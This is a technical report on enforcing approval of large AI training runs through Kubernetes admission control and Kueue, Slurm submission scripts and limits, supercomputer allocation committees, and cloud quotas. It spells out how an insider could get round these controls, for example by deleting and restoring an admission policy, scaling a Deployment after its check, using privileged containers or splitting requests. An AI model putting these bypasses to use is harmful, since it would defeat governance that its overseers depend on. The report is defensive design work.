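These controls apply only to jobs that Kueue manages. Verda preinstalls Kueue on its rented GPU clusters, but jobs without a queue label bypass it. This suits customers who mainly want an orderly queue. Together AI's instructions likewise have the user add the label and submit the job suspended, and Kueue later unsuspends it. A label that users can leave out does little to stop an insider from running an unapproved job.

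The sample policy that requires a queue label closes the gap only for Jobs and JobSets in namespaces that administrators have marked as managed by Kueue. Alternatively, Kueue's *Setup manageJobsWithoutQueueName* explains how to make Kueue manage unlabelled jobs in the namespaces meant for batch work. Either way, GPUs remain available without approval in other namespaces unless a quota or another rule blocks them.

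A user can also misstate a job's size. Kueue calculates quota usage from the resources a job requests, so a job that requests none counts as zero. Kueue publishes a second sample policy that rejects jobs whose containers lack any resource request or limit. That policy would accept a request for one processor core and no GPUs, so it does not guarantee an accurate GPU count.

Kueue assigns most jobs a "flavor", meaning a type of hardware, but it can also currently admit a job that has no flavor without waiting for a queue-wide AdmissionCheck. Jobs that request GPUs in the usual way get a flavor, so the risk comes from jobs that request nothing and reach the GPUs another way, such as through a privileged container, which has access to all the devices on its machine.

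### What admission control does not see

Admission modules do not receive requests that only read data. That matters little here, because reading a job does not start one. A more serious gap concerns the rules themselves. Kubernetes exempts these types of object from validating policies:

- ValidatingAdmissionPolicies and their bindings
- MutatingAdmissionPolicies and their bindings
- TokenReviews, LocalSubjectAccessReviews, SelfSubjectAccessReviews and SelfSubjectReviews, which are requests to check an identity or a permission

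The exemption for policies exists because a faulty policy could otherwise block changes to itself, and administrators might be unable to repair it. But the exemption also lets someone with enough privileges delete the 512-GPU rule or its binding, launch a job, and then restore what they deleted. The job would keep running. Webhook settings have the same weakness.

In May, Kubernetes (2026) announced a partial remedy that lets administrators store policies as files on the API server's disk, where nobody can change or delete them through the API. The server loads these policies before it accepts any requests, so there is no unprotected period after a restart. They can also protect ordinary policies, for instance by refusing any request to delete one with a "protected" label. The feature was experimental in version 1.36 and reached beta in August with version 1.37 (Sharma, Tineo et al., *Kubernetes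 v1.37*, 2026).

The 512-GPU rule could not move to disk unchanged, because it reads its list of approvals from a parameter object and, according to Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control*, policies on disk cannot do that. The company could leave the rule where it is and use a policy on disk to protect the rule and its binding. It should also let only the approval service edit the approval list, because adding a line to the list is an easier way to cheat than deleting the rule. Each API server reads its own copy of the files on disk, so a company with several servers in a cluster has to keep every copy up to date. Cluster administrators who control those machines can still edit the files.

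Some gaps depend on how the company writes its rule. Kubernetes lets users change the number of pods in a Deployment through a separate "scale" request. A rule that lists only Deployments doesn't cover that request, so a researcher could create a Deployment with one eight-GPU pod, pass the check, and then scale it to 500 pods.

Pods can also start without going through the API server. The agent program on each machine can read pod descriptions from a local folder and run them. It then tries to register each pod with the API server, but the pod keeps running even if an admission rule rejects the registration. Only someone with access to the machine's disk can start a pod this way.

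### Handing GPUs to a container

On many clusters, a small program called a device plugin runs on each GPU machine and reports the machine's GPUs to the agent there. When a pod requests eight GPUs, kube-scheduler finds a machine that has eight free. The agent on that machine picks the GPUs and passes their identifiers to the plugin. The plugin returns the device files and settings the container needs, and the agent starts the container with access to those GPUs.

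Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA) is a newer method whose core became stable in Kubernetes version 1.34 (Kubernetes, 2025). With DRA, a pod refers to a ResourceClaim, an object that describes the devices the pod needs. A driver on each machine publishes an inventory of that machine's devices. kube-scheduler assigns specific devices to the claim, and the driver prepares them for the container.

The 512-GPU rule can miss GPUs requested through DRA, because the number of GPUs may be in a claim or a claim template. These are separate objects, and a CEL rule that receives the job cannot look them up, so it would count zero GPUs. Since version 1.37, DRA drivers can also serve requests in the old format, so a company could keep that format and reject any job that refers to a claim.

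Counting GPUs is also about to get harder. Kubernetes 1.38, due on 16 December, should stabilize a feature that lets DRA drivers offer a GPU either whole or in smaller partitions, according to Linuxiac's *Kubernetes 1.38 Set to Improve Resource Management and Pod Evictions* (2026). A rule that counts devices would then have to distinguish a whole GPU from a partition.

Administrators can also use DRA to withhold GPUs by marking them as "tainted", which stops kube-scheduler from giving them to any job whose claim does not explicitly tolerate the taint. A company could taint its largest block of GPUs permanently and use an admission rule to allow the toleration only in claims with a valid approval. Without that rule, researchers could add the toleration themselves, because they write their own claims.

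The driver could also refuse to hand over GPUs unless it finds a valid approval. This check would still work if someone had deleted the admission rule or skipped the queue. A device plugin is poorly suited to it because the agent sends the plugin only the GPU identifiers, not the pod's name. A DRA driver receives the claim's name, which it could use to find the pod and look up its approval. Standard drivers do not do this, so the company would have to write its own version and maintain it on every GPU machine.

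Such a driver would prepare eight GPUs at a time and could not distinguish a test on one machine from a run on 500. It would therefore need an approval for every pod, or a signed statement of the job's total size from the control plane. It also could not stop a privileged container from opening the GPUs on its machine without requesting them. The company would still need an admission rule that keeps privileged containers off its GPU machines, much like the limits on container privileges that OpenAI described in 2024.

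## Slurm: submission scripts, service levels and account limits on supercomputers

Many supercomputing centres and some AI developers use an open-source scheduler called Slurm instead of Kubernetes. NVIDIA announced in December 2025 that it had bought Slurm's main developer, SchedMD. Cherney and Nellis reported for Reuters in April 2026 that, by SchedMD's count, Slurm helps run about 60% of the world's supercomputers. Meta, Mistral and Anthropic use it for some tasks, including parts of AI training. In *System architecture*, Lockwood considers Slurm well suited to training, where all the chips work in step, but of little use for serving finished models.

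A Slurm cluster has a central controller program, an agent on each machine, and usually a database of users, projects and limits. Users submit jobs with `sbatch`, which queues a script to run later, or with `srun` and `salloc`, which also support interactive work.

An approval rule could use either a script that the controller runs on each submission or the limits in the database. The script can read most of the request, but it is difficult to count GPUs with it. The limits work well for counting GPUs but apply regardless of a job's purpose.

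### The submission script

Administrators usually write the script, a type of "job_submit plugin", in Lua, a small programming language. According to SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API*, the controller calls the script for every job submitted, by any command or through Slurm's web interface. The script receives the user's ID, the options the user set, and a list of the partitions (groups of machines) the user may use. It can change the request, or reject it by returning an error code and a message.

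The controller holds internal locks while the script runs, and runs only one copy at a time, so a slow script delays the whole cluster. An approval check should therefore read a local list of approvals instead of waiting for a remote database.

If the script is invalid when the controller starts, the controller shuts down. If someone breaks or deletes the script later, the controller keeps using the last version that worked. That protects an existing rule, but a company that makes a typing error when adding an approval rule could keep running the old script without noticing. TensorWave's *Job Submission Lua Plugin*, a guide for customers who rent GPU clusters, warns that a script that fails to load may do nothing.

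As in Kubernetes, the rule also has to cover changes to a job after a user submits it. The controller calls a second function in the script, `slurm_job_modify`, for these changes.

The second function needs its own logic because it receives only the requested changes and the existing job record. A request to go from one machine to 500 may not include a GPU count, so the rule has to look up the number per machine in the record. TensorWave's sample script skips this step and requires every submission or change to specify eight GPUs per machine. It would therefore reject a request that only changes a time limit, which is inconvenient but safe.

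Neither function runs again when a job returns to the queue, for example after a machine fails, as Palancher (2026) notes in *Announcing slurm-quota*. The job would therefore restart even if its approval had expired.

A later check can close this gap. SchedMD's *slurm.conf* describes a setting, PrologSlurmctld, that names a program the controller runs just before it grants a job its machines. The controller waits for the program to finish, so the program has time to query an approval database, and it can cancel the job. If the program fails, Slurm returns the job to the queue or kills it, so an error in the check does not let the job run.

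Slurm can run a similar program, Prolog, on each machine. Prolog is poorly suited to refusing jobs because, when it fails, Slurm also takes the machine out of service. Rejecting a 500-machine job this way could leave administrators with all 500 to restore.

### Counting GPUs in a request

Users can request GPUs per machine, per task, per processor socket or for the whole job. SchedMD's *Example job_submit.lua file for Slurm* shows that each form arrives in a different field, so a rule that reads only one field will miss the others. Christopher Coffey, another administrator, ran into this problem by accident when he encouraged his users to switch to the simpler option `--gpus=1`. His script stopped detecting their GPUs, as he described in a 2020 exchange with Hansen, *Getting --gpus -request in job_submit.lua*.

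A script that reads all four fields still has to calculate the total. Baney (2024), in *Enforcing relative resource restrictions in submission script*, wanted to limit the processors and memory a job could take for each GPU. He listed four of the combinations of options that his script would have to catch. He asked whether the script could instead read the total that Slurm calculates, but Slurm creates that record only after the script has run. The only reply referred him back to the submission script.

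The script also runs before Slurm fills in default values, so the number of machines may be blank. The safest approach is to accept one form of request and reject everything else. SchedMD's short example rejects jobs that don't state a number of machines, and TensorWave's sample accepts only jobs with exactly eight GPUs per machine. With both rules, a job's total number of GPUs is eight times its number of machines.

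The script also needs to find the approval reference. The job's comment field is a better place for it than an environment variable (a named setting that a program inherits when it starts), because the comment is part of the job request itself. Only `sbatch` sends environment variables to the controller, so jobs from `srun` and `salloc` arrive without them. Jobs from Slurm Bridge, an add-on that lets Slurm schedule work for Kubernetes, also arrive without them. *CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update* (Jacobsen, 2026) explains that these jobs have no batch script or environment and are only requests for Slurm to allocate resources.

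A company might want to exempt interactive work, but the script cannot reliably tell which command prepared a request, as a SchedMD engineer explained in Svensgaard (2021), *Limit srun allocation to one node*. Slurm also has a filter that runs on the user's side and receives all the options in a consistent form, but SchedMD's *cli_filter_plugins.shtml* warns against relying on it for security because users can bypass it.

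The official example script accepts any submission or change from root, the Linux administrator account. A company that copied those lines into its approval rule would exempt everyone with root access. Someone with root access on the controller's machine could edit the script anyway, but removing the exemption would still help against people who have root access only on other machines.

### Accounts and service levels

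Limits avoid most of the counting problem because Slurm applies them to its own calculation of what a job needs. Each limit is attached to a point in a tree, with the cluster at the top, accounts below it, and users below the accounts. An account is like a bank account for a project, and a user may belong to several. Slurm calls each combination of cluster, account and user an association, which can also include a partition.

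Jobs also have a quality of service (QOS), a service level that sets their priority, limits and which other jobs they may preempt. In a guide to setting up Slurm, AWS Labs creates one QOS for research jobs of up to 72 hours and another for interactive work, which is limited to an hour per job and four GPUs in total.

Limits set in different places can conflict. SchedMD's *Resource Limits* gives the order in which Slurm checks them: the partition's QOS, the job's QOS, the user, the accounts from the bottom of the tree up, the cluster, and the partition itself. For most limits, Slurm applies the first one it finds, so a generous QOS can override a strict cap on an account. This is useful for an approved run, but permission to use that QOS becomes almost as sensitive as the approval.

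Slurm calls anything it can count and limit a trackable resource, or TRES. Processors, memory and GPUs are all examples. The limits differ in what happens to a job that exceeds them:

| Limit | What it caps | What Slurm does |
|---|---|---|
| MaxTRESPerJob | The size of one job | Leaves the job waiting, or rejects it if its QOS has the DenyOnLimit flag |
| GrpTRES | What a group's running jobs hold at once | Leaves the job waiting until others finish; with DenyOnLimit, rejects a job that exceeds the cap by itself |
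| GrpTRESMins | A group's total use, such as GPU-minutes | Kills running jobs and starts no new ones, unless the `safe` setting is on |
| MaxSubmitJobs | The number of running and waiting jobs | Rejects the job |

With the `safe` setting, Slurm checks the cap on total use when a job launches. It starts the job only if the remaining budget covers the job's full time limit, and it never kills a running job for exceeding a limit.

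*Job remains "PENDING" with reason "QOSMaxGRESPerUser"* (Gestió Servidors, 2025) describes a cluster where each user was limited to one GPU and 25 submitted jobs. Slurm rejected the 26th job with an error message, but it left a job that asked for two GPUs waiting in the queue, which surprised the administrator. Another administrator suggested the DenyOnLimit flag to have such jobs rejected.

Neither outcome gives the job any GPUs, but a waiting job can start without further action if someone raises the limit. If they raise it for a different run in the same account, an unapproved job that is already waiting could start first. DenyOnLimit avoids this for jobs that exceed the cap by themselves.

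### Limits that have no effect

Slurm stores these limits but does not enforce them until administrators turn on the AccountingStorageEnforce setting, which is off by default.

Dennis (2022), in *Experiencing issue when have "AccountingStorageEnforce" in slurm.conf*, describes limiting users at NEC Labs to four GPUs each. Slurm did not enforce the limit because the AccountingStorageEnforce setting was missing, which Dennis discovered after a user complained that others were exceeding the limit. When he added the setting, another user could no longer submit jobs, so he removed it. SchedMD traced the problem to jobs that did not name a QOS. Slurm assigned them one called "normal", which nobody had permission to use. Dennis gave everyone access to it and restored the setting, and the limits worked within a week of his first report.

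Slurm tracks processors and memory by default, but administrators have to add GPUs to the list of tracked resources before they can cap them. They should also cap GPUs in general instead of a particular model. If a cap covers only GPUs of the type "tesla", a user who requests two GPUs without naming a type can receive two Teslas, and Slurm won't apply the cap. For sites that cap particular models, SchedMD suggests a submission script that rejects GPU requests that don't name a type.

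Limits can fail even when these settings look right. *Strict GrpTRESMins limit* (Wilczek, 2024) describes a user who used 184,311 GPU-minutes in less than two weeks despite a cap of 10,000. Enforcement was on, and Wilczek did not know the cause. The cap belonged to the user's association with one partition, so GPU time on other partitions may not have counted. A company that depends on a cap should test it by submitting a job that would exceed it.

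### Budgets that refill

By default, a GrpTRESMins budget refills over time because Slurm keeps reducing the usage counted against it, with a half-life of seven days. Slurm does this because it uses the same counter for fair-share scheduling, which lowers the priority of projects that have used a lot recently.

Gil (2022) reports in *GrpTRESMins and GrpTRESRaw usage* that his project's recorded use at a French national computing centre fell from 15,805 to 15,729 processor-minutes in half an hour while nothing was running.

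With a half-life of seven days, a cap of one million GPU-minutes would never stop a project that kept 68 GPUs busy, even though the project would use nearly 36 million GPU-minutes in a year. If a project runs *g* GPUs continuously, its counter rises by *g* GPU-minutes every minute while older use fades. The counter levels off at *g* × *h* / ln 2, where *h* is the half-life in minutes. Seven days is 10,080 minutes, so the counter settles at about 14,500 × *g*, which is just under one million for 68 GPUs.

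Administrators can turn off the fading of recorded use for the whole cluster, but then old use counts against a project's priority until someone resets the count. SchedMD's *Quality of Service (QOS)* describes a narrower fix, the NoDecay flag, which preserves the usage counter of a single QOS. The cap must also be set on the same QOS. Gil first set NoDecay on his QOSs but left the cap on the account, where use continued to fade.

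A job counts against only one QOS, so users must have no other QOS in the same account that they could use to avoid the budget. Gil found that capping one QOS worked but stopped his users from choosing between several. Palancher's tool, slurm-quota, instead keeps its own count of GPU time and enforces budgets through the submission script.

### A budget for one approved run

Computing centres already use budgets of this sort, often set by committees. *SLURM GPU billing*, from the Discoverer supercomputer in Bulgaria, gives the example of a project with a budget of 300,000 GPU-minutes. It adds a second cap on a weighted charge for all the resources a job uses, so that a project cannot keep occupying a whole eight-GPU machine while being charged for only one GPU.

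An AI developer could do the same for the 4,000-GPU run. Six weeks is 60,480 minutes, so the run needs 241,920,000 GPU-minutes, and the approvers might allow 250 million. An administrator gives the project its own account and QOS and places low caps on everyone else, represented here by an account called "vision":

```
# The approved run
sacctmgr add qos run0142 set Flags=DenyOnLimit,NoDecay \
  GrpTRES=gres/gpu=4096 GrpTRESMins=gres/gpu=250000000
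sacctmgr add account run0142 QOS=run0142 DefaultQOS=run0142
sacctmgr add user alice Account=run0142

# Everyone else
sacctmgr modify qos normal set Flags=DenyOnLimit \
  MaxTRESPerUser=gres/gpu=512
sacctmgr modify account vision set GrpTRES=gres/gpu=512 \
  GrpTRESMins=gres/gpu=1000000
```

The cluster's configuration file must also turn on enforcement of associations, limits and QOS, set the `safe` option, and add GPUs to the tracked resources.

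Alice can now submit the run under the account "run0142". If she asks for 4,000 GPUs for six weeks, the job fits the budget and can start when the machines are free. If she asks for seven weeks, the job would need about 282 million GPU-minutes, which is over the budget, so Slurm will not start it. Bob, who belongs only to "vision", gets an error message if he submits the same job under that account. He cannot charge it to "run0142" because he has no association with that account.

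The caps on "vision" also limit attempts to split a large run, because the account can use no more than 512 GPUs at once. Unlike a Kubernetes quota, which covers a single namespace, the per-user cap on the "normal" QOS would limit Bob to 512 GPUs even if he belonged to ten accounts. A group of colleagues could still combine their shares.

The low caps need a time budget as well, because an account that kept 512 GPUs busy for a year would use 269 million GPU-minutes, more than the approved run. The cap of one million GPU-minutes on "vision" lets the account use 512 GPUs for about 33 hours before it has to slow down. The fading does little harm here, since the cap still limits continuous use to about 68 GPUs. That is enough for many fine-tuning jobs, so a company worried about those would need an approval check on small jobs too.

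The budget, like the approval reference in Kubernetes, isn't tied to the approved code and data. If the approved run finishes on schedule, it leaves about eight million GPU-minutes unused, enough to run 64 GPUs for almost three months. The company should therefore close the account as soon as the run ends.

If the company withdraws its approval for a run, it can also stop the run by closing the account. According to SchedMD, deleting an association immediately cancels all its running and waiting jobs. Lowering the budget would not stop the run, because Slurm doesn't cancel running jobs to satisfy a new limit. Anyone with enough administrator rights can raise the cap or add Bob to the account with a single command.

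A Slurm add-on called pam_slurm_adopt partly defends against people who bypass the scheduler by logging in to a GPU machine directly. Administrators commonly configure it to refuse logins from users who have no job on that machine. If a user does have a job there, the add-on can place programs they start through the login inside that job.

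## Allocation committees at national supercomputing centres

Committees set many of the budgets that Slurm enforces at public supercomputing centres. Researchers ask for computing time months in advance, experts judge their proposals, and only the successful teams get an account with hours in it. The US Department of Energy has run its main programme of this kind, INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), since the early 2000s. INCITE allocates up to 60% of the time on two of the world's fastest supercomputers, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago.

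### How INCITE chooses projects

Researchers in the United States or abroad can answer INCITE's yearly call for proposals, whether they work for universities, national laboratories, companies or federal agencies. A company may keep its results proprietary if it pays the full cost of the computing.

Awards usually range from 500,000 to 2 million node-hours (one node-hour is one machine used for one hour). According to OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?*, Frontier has 9,408 machines with four accelerators each. A million node-hours there is four million accelerator-hours, about what the 4,000-GPU run in the Slurm example would need. Some projects train AI models. For 2026, Anouar Benali of Qubit Pharmaceuticals received 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora to build foundation models (general models adaptable to many tasks) for designing drugs that target RNA.

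Each proposal goes through two reviews over about four months. Panels of international experts, one for each discipline, judge the scientific merit, the method, the team's qualifications and whether the requested hours are reasonable. Staff at the computing centres separately assess whether the team is technically ready to make good use of such a large machine, based on benchmark results or plans for developing the software. Applicants can produce the benchmarks beforehand on a small discretionary allocation. A committee of the programme's manager and the centres' directors, directors of science and senior managers then decides the awards, relying mainly on the panels' rankings.

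For 2026 the committee chose 75 projects from 143 proposals, or about 52% (INCITE, 2025). Applicants had asked for more than 141 million node-hours. For 2024 it chose 75 from 108 proposals, or about 69%, according to HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects*. A team's chances depend partly on how many others apply, so the acceptance rate could fall without the proposals getting worse. That is unavoidable when a committee shares out scarce machines, but it would be strange for a safety approval to depend on the number of applicants.

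### From an award to a running job

Rommie Amaro of the University of California, San Diego, won 1,228,800 node-hours on Frontier for 2026 to study a protein on the surface of HIV. That is enough to use all of Frontier for more than five days, but the award alone doesn't allow anyone to log in.

The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which runs Frontier, requires a project's leader to sign an agreement and go through a personnel check that can take 15 days or more. Export-control staff check whether the work will use or produce sensitive data, and the leader's institution must sign a user agreement. OLCF then creates the project and gives it an ID and a budget of hours. Everyone on the team, including the leader, applies for a personal account. The leader approves each application, and foreign nationals wait another 15 to 35 days for a separate check.

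Renaud (2025), in *OLCF Best Practices & New User Overview*, explains that users get access to machines only through their projects, and lose that access when they leave the project or the project ends. For ordinary users this comes fairly close to Anderson's requirement that the check is always invoked, since nobody has a personal allowance to use outside a project. OLCF staff with root privileges are an exception because they can log in as other users.

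However, the committee approves a project, not each job within it. OLCF's published procedures include no step for comparing each job with the proposal before the job starts. The closest equivalent is the software list that each project submits with its application. OLCF may review anything the team wants to add later, and Renaud warns that AI tools "may require careful review". OLCF's rules also restrict all use to the scope of the approved project and allow staff to monitor everything on the system. A researcher who used the project's hours to fine-tune an unrelated model would break those rules, but Slurm would still run the job.

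### When the hours run out

A project that has used up its allocation can usually still run jobs, but at lower priority. Renaud says that OLCF lowers the priority of projects that exceed their allocation or limits their jobs, but does not disable them.

Argonne is more generous, particularly to large jobs. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Queue and Scheduling Policy* lets a project that has used up its hours keep running jobs that fill at least a fifth of the machine in the regular queues until it reaches 125% of its budget. This exception applies during the first 11 months of the year. The project's smaller jobs go to a low-priority queue, as do all its jobs once it passes 125%. A developer worried about secret training would want the opposite, with the least leniency for the biggest jobs.

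The department's computing centre at Berkeley, NERSC, is stricter. Once a project's balance falls below zero, members without hours in another project can submit jobs only to an "overrun" queue, where jobs aren't charged but have the lowest priority. NERSC finalises its accounts once a day, so a project could exceed its allocation for some hours before the restriction takes effect. NSC, a Swedish centre, describes its cap in *The hard limit for how much computing time a project may use*, but still starts jobs of under 24 hours from blocked projects if enough machines are idle.

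These policies make sense for science because an idle supercomputer wastes public money and a low-priority job takes little away from other users. But an unapproved training run is no safer on idle machines, so a developer would have to configure its scheduler to refuse such jobs outright.

Public centres can also block jobs when they choose to. OLCF penalises late reports more harshly than exceeding an allocation. It suspends a project's job submissions if its quarterly report is a month late, and the logins of everyone on the project after three months.

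Extending a budget can take far fewer people than approving it did. According to NERSC's *Requesting an Increase in Allocation*, the project's leader fills in a form with a justification, and an allocation manager reviews it and provides the time. Argonne is more cautious and has its scheduling committee, allocations committee and management all review requests for extra hours. OLCF's Resource Utilization Council meets every week to consider exceptions, such as longer jobs or higher priority. A developer would do better to follow Argonne. If one manager can enlarge a budget that five people approved, an insider could persuade the five to approve a modest run and then ask the manager for more.

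Centres also take back hours that projects are slow to use. An INCITE project at the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) that has used only 5% of a million-hour allocation by 1 May can lose 285,000 of its remaining 950,000 hours. OLCF does this to avoid waste, but the practice would also leave less spare compute for insiders to misuse.

### Routes with fewer approvers

The Department of Energy (DOE) holds a second yearly competition, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), for work of special interest to the department. The DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* limits each project to 2 million node-hours on Frontier, and the office rejects larger requests without review.

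Oak Ridge also sets aside about 10% of Frontier's hours as a director's discretionary share. Researchers can apply at any time, and the Resource Utilization Council and independent referees review the requests. A typical project gets 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours. That is very little for Frontier, but 20,000 node-hours would keep 512 accelerators busy for six and a half days, enough for a good deal of fine-tuning.

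The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (JU), a public body that provides access to supercomputers across Europe, has access routes with very different approval times. IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, a guide from a Czech centre, gives the decision times for research projects. Small companies and startups that work on AI can get access faster. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* promises approval within four working days for up to 50,000 GPU-hours, and EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access* takes at most two working days.

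According to *Resource allocation*, by Finland's national centre, CSC, the centre processes requests for small packages immediately, sends medium ones to a resource officer, and sends large ones to a board.

| Route | Who or what decides | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Expert panels, centre staff and an awards committee | About five months after the deadline |
| EuroHPC Extreme Scale | Scientific experts, plus a technical check | Up to six months after the deadline |
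| EuroHPC Regular | Scientific experts, plus a technical check | Up to four months after the deadline |
| EuroHPC Development | A technical check | Up to three weeks |
| CSC, large | A board of CSC staff | One to two weeks |
| CSC, medium | A resource officer | One to four weekdays |
| EuroHPC Playground | Eligibility and technical checks | Up to two working days |
| CSC, small | Apparently no reviewer | Immediate |

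When small requests get only light review, people have an incentive to split large ones. CSC slows this down by making applicants wait seven days after a small grant, or 21 days after a medium or large one, before applying again. It also tends to give new projects a small grant first, and more once they have shown what they did with it.

The United States has a newer programme specifically for AI, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024. Federal agencies and private companies contribute the computing, so an approved project still depends on the owner of each machine to open an account and enforce the limit.

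### What a private developer could copy

INCITE's criteria would not identify someone who planned to misuse a model. A respected team with well-tested software and an important question would score highly even if one member meant to hide data in the training set. The centres carry out some security checks. For example, OLCF refuses applicants from countries such as Iran and North Korea and bans information about weapons design from its machines. But those rules concern who gets access and what information they handle. A developer would have to add its own questions, such as who will control the finished model and who has inspected the training data.

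Independent review is probably the feature most worth copying, and the hardest to copy. INCITE's panels of outside experts rank the proposals before the centres' managers choose. The managers are not always independent of the applicants. For example, INCITE (2026) lists an award of a million Frontier node-hours to Gaute Hagen, who works at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The outside ranking makes such an award easier to trust. OpenAI's proposed reviewers, by contrast, all work for the company that wants the run.

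A developer could hire outside experts as reviewers, but many of the best qualified will work for its competitors, and all of them would need to see confidential material. INCITE avoids this second problem by forbidding proprietary information in proposals, even those for commercial work. The same rule would defeat the purpose of the review at an AI company, because evidence of a hidden loyalty would most likely be in the confidential data and code.

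Publishing awards is easier, at least within the company. INCITE's list gives each project's leader, title, summary and hours on each machine, and CSC may publish the resources a project has used as well as those it received. If the company kept a similar register open to all staff, an engineer who noticed 500 busy machines could look up what they were meant to be running. A public register would reveal the company's plans to competitors, but the company could share it with auditors in confidence.

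INCITE also reviews multi-year awards annually to check whether the team has met its milestones and whether the scope of the work has changed. A six-week training run would end long before its first annual review. Checking the scope would still be useful during the run, for example before the team moves from pretraining to RL or adds a new source of data.

INCITE's calendar would be too slow for AI developers. The last call closed on 15 June 2026 for machine time in 2027, so a team that had its idea a week later will probably have to wait until January 2028. Much of this delay comes from rationing, because a committee that ranks proposals against one another has to collect them all first. A safety committee can review each run separately, as soon as the paperwork arrives. CSC's board meets every two weeks, and a developer preparing a run on thousands of chips could often fit a two-week review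 into the time it spends getting the data and machines ready.

Changes made after approval would be a bigger problem. INCITE can approve work months ahead because it approves a broad research plan and a number of hours, and leaves the details to the team. If an approval names the exact code and data, a few days of ordinary engineering can make it out of date, and the company would have to decide which changes require the committee to review the run again.

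## Cloud provider quotas and organisation policies as outside limits on a developer

A developer that rents accelerators from a cloud provider can start only as many as the provider's quota allows. The developer's own administrators can also set an organisation policy, which is a rule for people in their company. The two controls are easy to confuse because either can make a launch fail with an error message. Administrators can remove an organisation policy on their own, but they normally need the provider's agreement to raise a quota.

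### Quotas and policies on the large clouds

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sets separate quotas for each customer account in each region (a group of data centres). It measures them in virtual processor cores (vCPUs), even for machines built around accelerators. *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, from the manual for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, gives a default quota of five vCPUs for ordinary machines and zero for the P and Trn families, which contain NVIDIA GPUs and Amazon's own training chips respectively. A new account can't start any P or Trn machines until its quota is raised. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*, a launch request that would exceed the quota fails.

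When a customer asks for a higher quota, AWS support staff may approve the request, deny it or approve part of it, and an increase can take a couple of days. But some increases involve no human judgement. AWS (2025) announced a feature that adjusts quotas automatically as a customer's usage grows. According to AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management*, customers have to opt in. The feature then files a request once usage passes 80% of a quota, and AWS processes it by machine, without a support case. According to the manual for its European cloud, AWS also automatically raises quotas on rented machines based on usage. Automatic increases suit a growing web shop, but they make quotas a poor barrier against somebody who wants to use more.

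AWS calls its organisation policies service control policies. They apply to an organisation, a group of accounts under one company. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* describes them as upper limits on what people in those accounts may do. A policy never grants a permission, but if it denies an action, nobody in the account can take it, including the root user, who otherwise has full rights. An administrator could use a policy to block all but one account from starting P machines.

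The documentation lists some exemptions. The most important is the management account, which creates the organisation and controls its policies. Policies don't affect users in that account, so someone there with the right permissions could start machines that a policy blocks in other accounts. Policies also don't restrict service-linked roles, the identities that AWS services use to act on a customer's behalf. AWS's Auto Scaling service starts machines through such a role, so an existing group of machines might keep growing after a policy bars staff from starting machines.

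Quotas cover both gaps because they apply to the management account and to machines that Auto Scaling starts. A developer could leave the management account's accelerator quotas at zero and run nothing there.

An administrator can also switch off service control policies for the whole organisation. AWS then detaches them all and does not reattach them if somebody switches the feature back on. An insider could delete a Kubernetes rule, launch a job and put the rule back within minutes. After switching off service control policies, they would have to reattach every policy by hand, which would give colleagues longer to notice.

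Google Cloud has the same two controls. It sets GPU quotas for each project and region, and also caps a project's total GPUs across all regions. Administrators can write organisation policy constraints that restrict the types of machine a project may create, and the project's owner cannot lift them. Google has no equivalent of the exempt management account, but anyone with the policy administrator role can change a constraint or override it for one project. Microsoft's Azure sets vCPU quotas for each subscription, region and machine family. Azure Policy, its counterpart to these organisation policies, can either block a forbidden machine or only record it, and administrators can grant exemptions with an expiry date.

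Quotas and organisation policies may be starting to become less distinct. AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* describes a new version of its service, open to a limited number of customers, in which AWS writes the policies itself. One of them stops users from taking their account out of the organisation, and nobody in the project can change it. Others block new machines and training jobs when a project nears its spending limit. If AWS offered a large developer a similar organisation policy for accelerators, the developer's own administrators could not remove it.

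### A quota that two officers must ask for

Suppose a developer rents machines with eight GPUs and 192 vCPUs each, a common size on AWS. The developer's quota is 768 vCPUs, enough for four machines. The 4,000-GPU run from the earlier examples needs 500 machines, or 96,000 vCPUs. Under the developer's contract, AWS may raise the quota only if two named officers request it, such as the head of safety and the finance director.

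The process would go as follows:

1. A researcher tries to start a fifth machine, and the launch fails. AWS's *How do I troubleshoot InstanceLimitExceeded errors* gives a typical message: "Your quota allows for 0 more running instance(s)." This works today.
2. Both officers review the planned run and agree to it. AWS has no built-in way to require the second officer's agreement, so this step would exist only in the contract.
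3. One of them files the request. This works today, but the record has a single field for the requester, according to AWS's *RequestedServiceQuotaChange* (2019), so the second officer's agreement would have to reach AWS separately.
4. AWS support decides. Staff already review requests, but they would have to learn to refuse any that lacked the second officer's agreement.

The developer can enforce part of this itself. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Service Quotas* lists the right to request an increase as an ordinary permission, which a company can deny to most of its staff. None of the conditions that it lists for these permissions involves a second approver. A service control policy could reserve the permission for one role:

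```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": [
      "servicequotas:RequestServiceQuotaIncrease",
      "servicequotas:StartAutoManagement",
      "servicequotas:UpdateAutoManagement"
    ],
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "ArnNotLike": {
        "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/quota-officer"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The last two actions cover the automatic requests. The developer could give the "quota-officer" role to a small program that files a request only after verifying both officers' signatures. This would create a two-person rule from existing parts, but the developer's administrators could bypass it by editing the program, changing the policy or making the request from the management account. The contract would make it an outside limit, because AWS staff would still expect to hear from both officers.

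AWS already sells a product that, if extended, could properly enforce approval requirements for quota increases. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* describes a service that holds a sensitive operation until a team of approvers has voted for it. So far it covers only certain operations in AWS's backup and payment encryption services, such as restoring data from a protected vault. Adding quota increases seems to require only modest engineering work, though AWS has not announced plans to do this.

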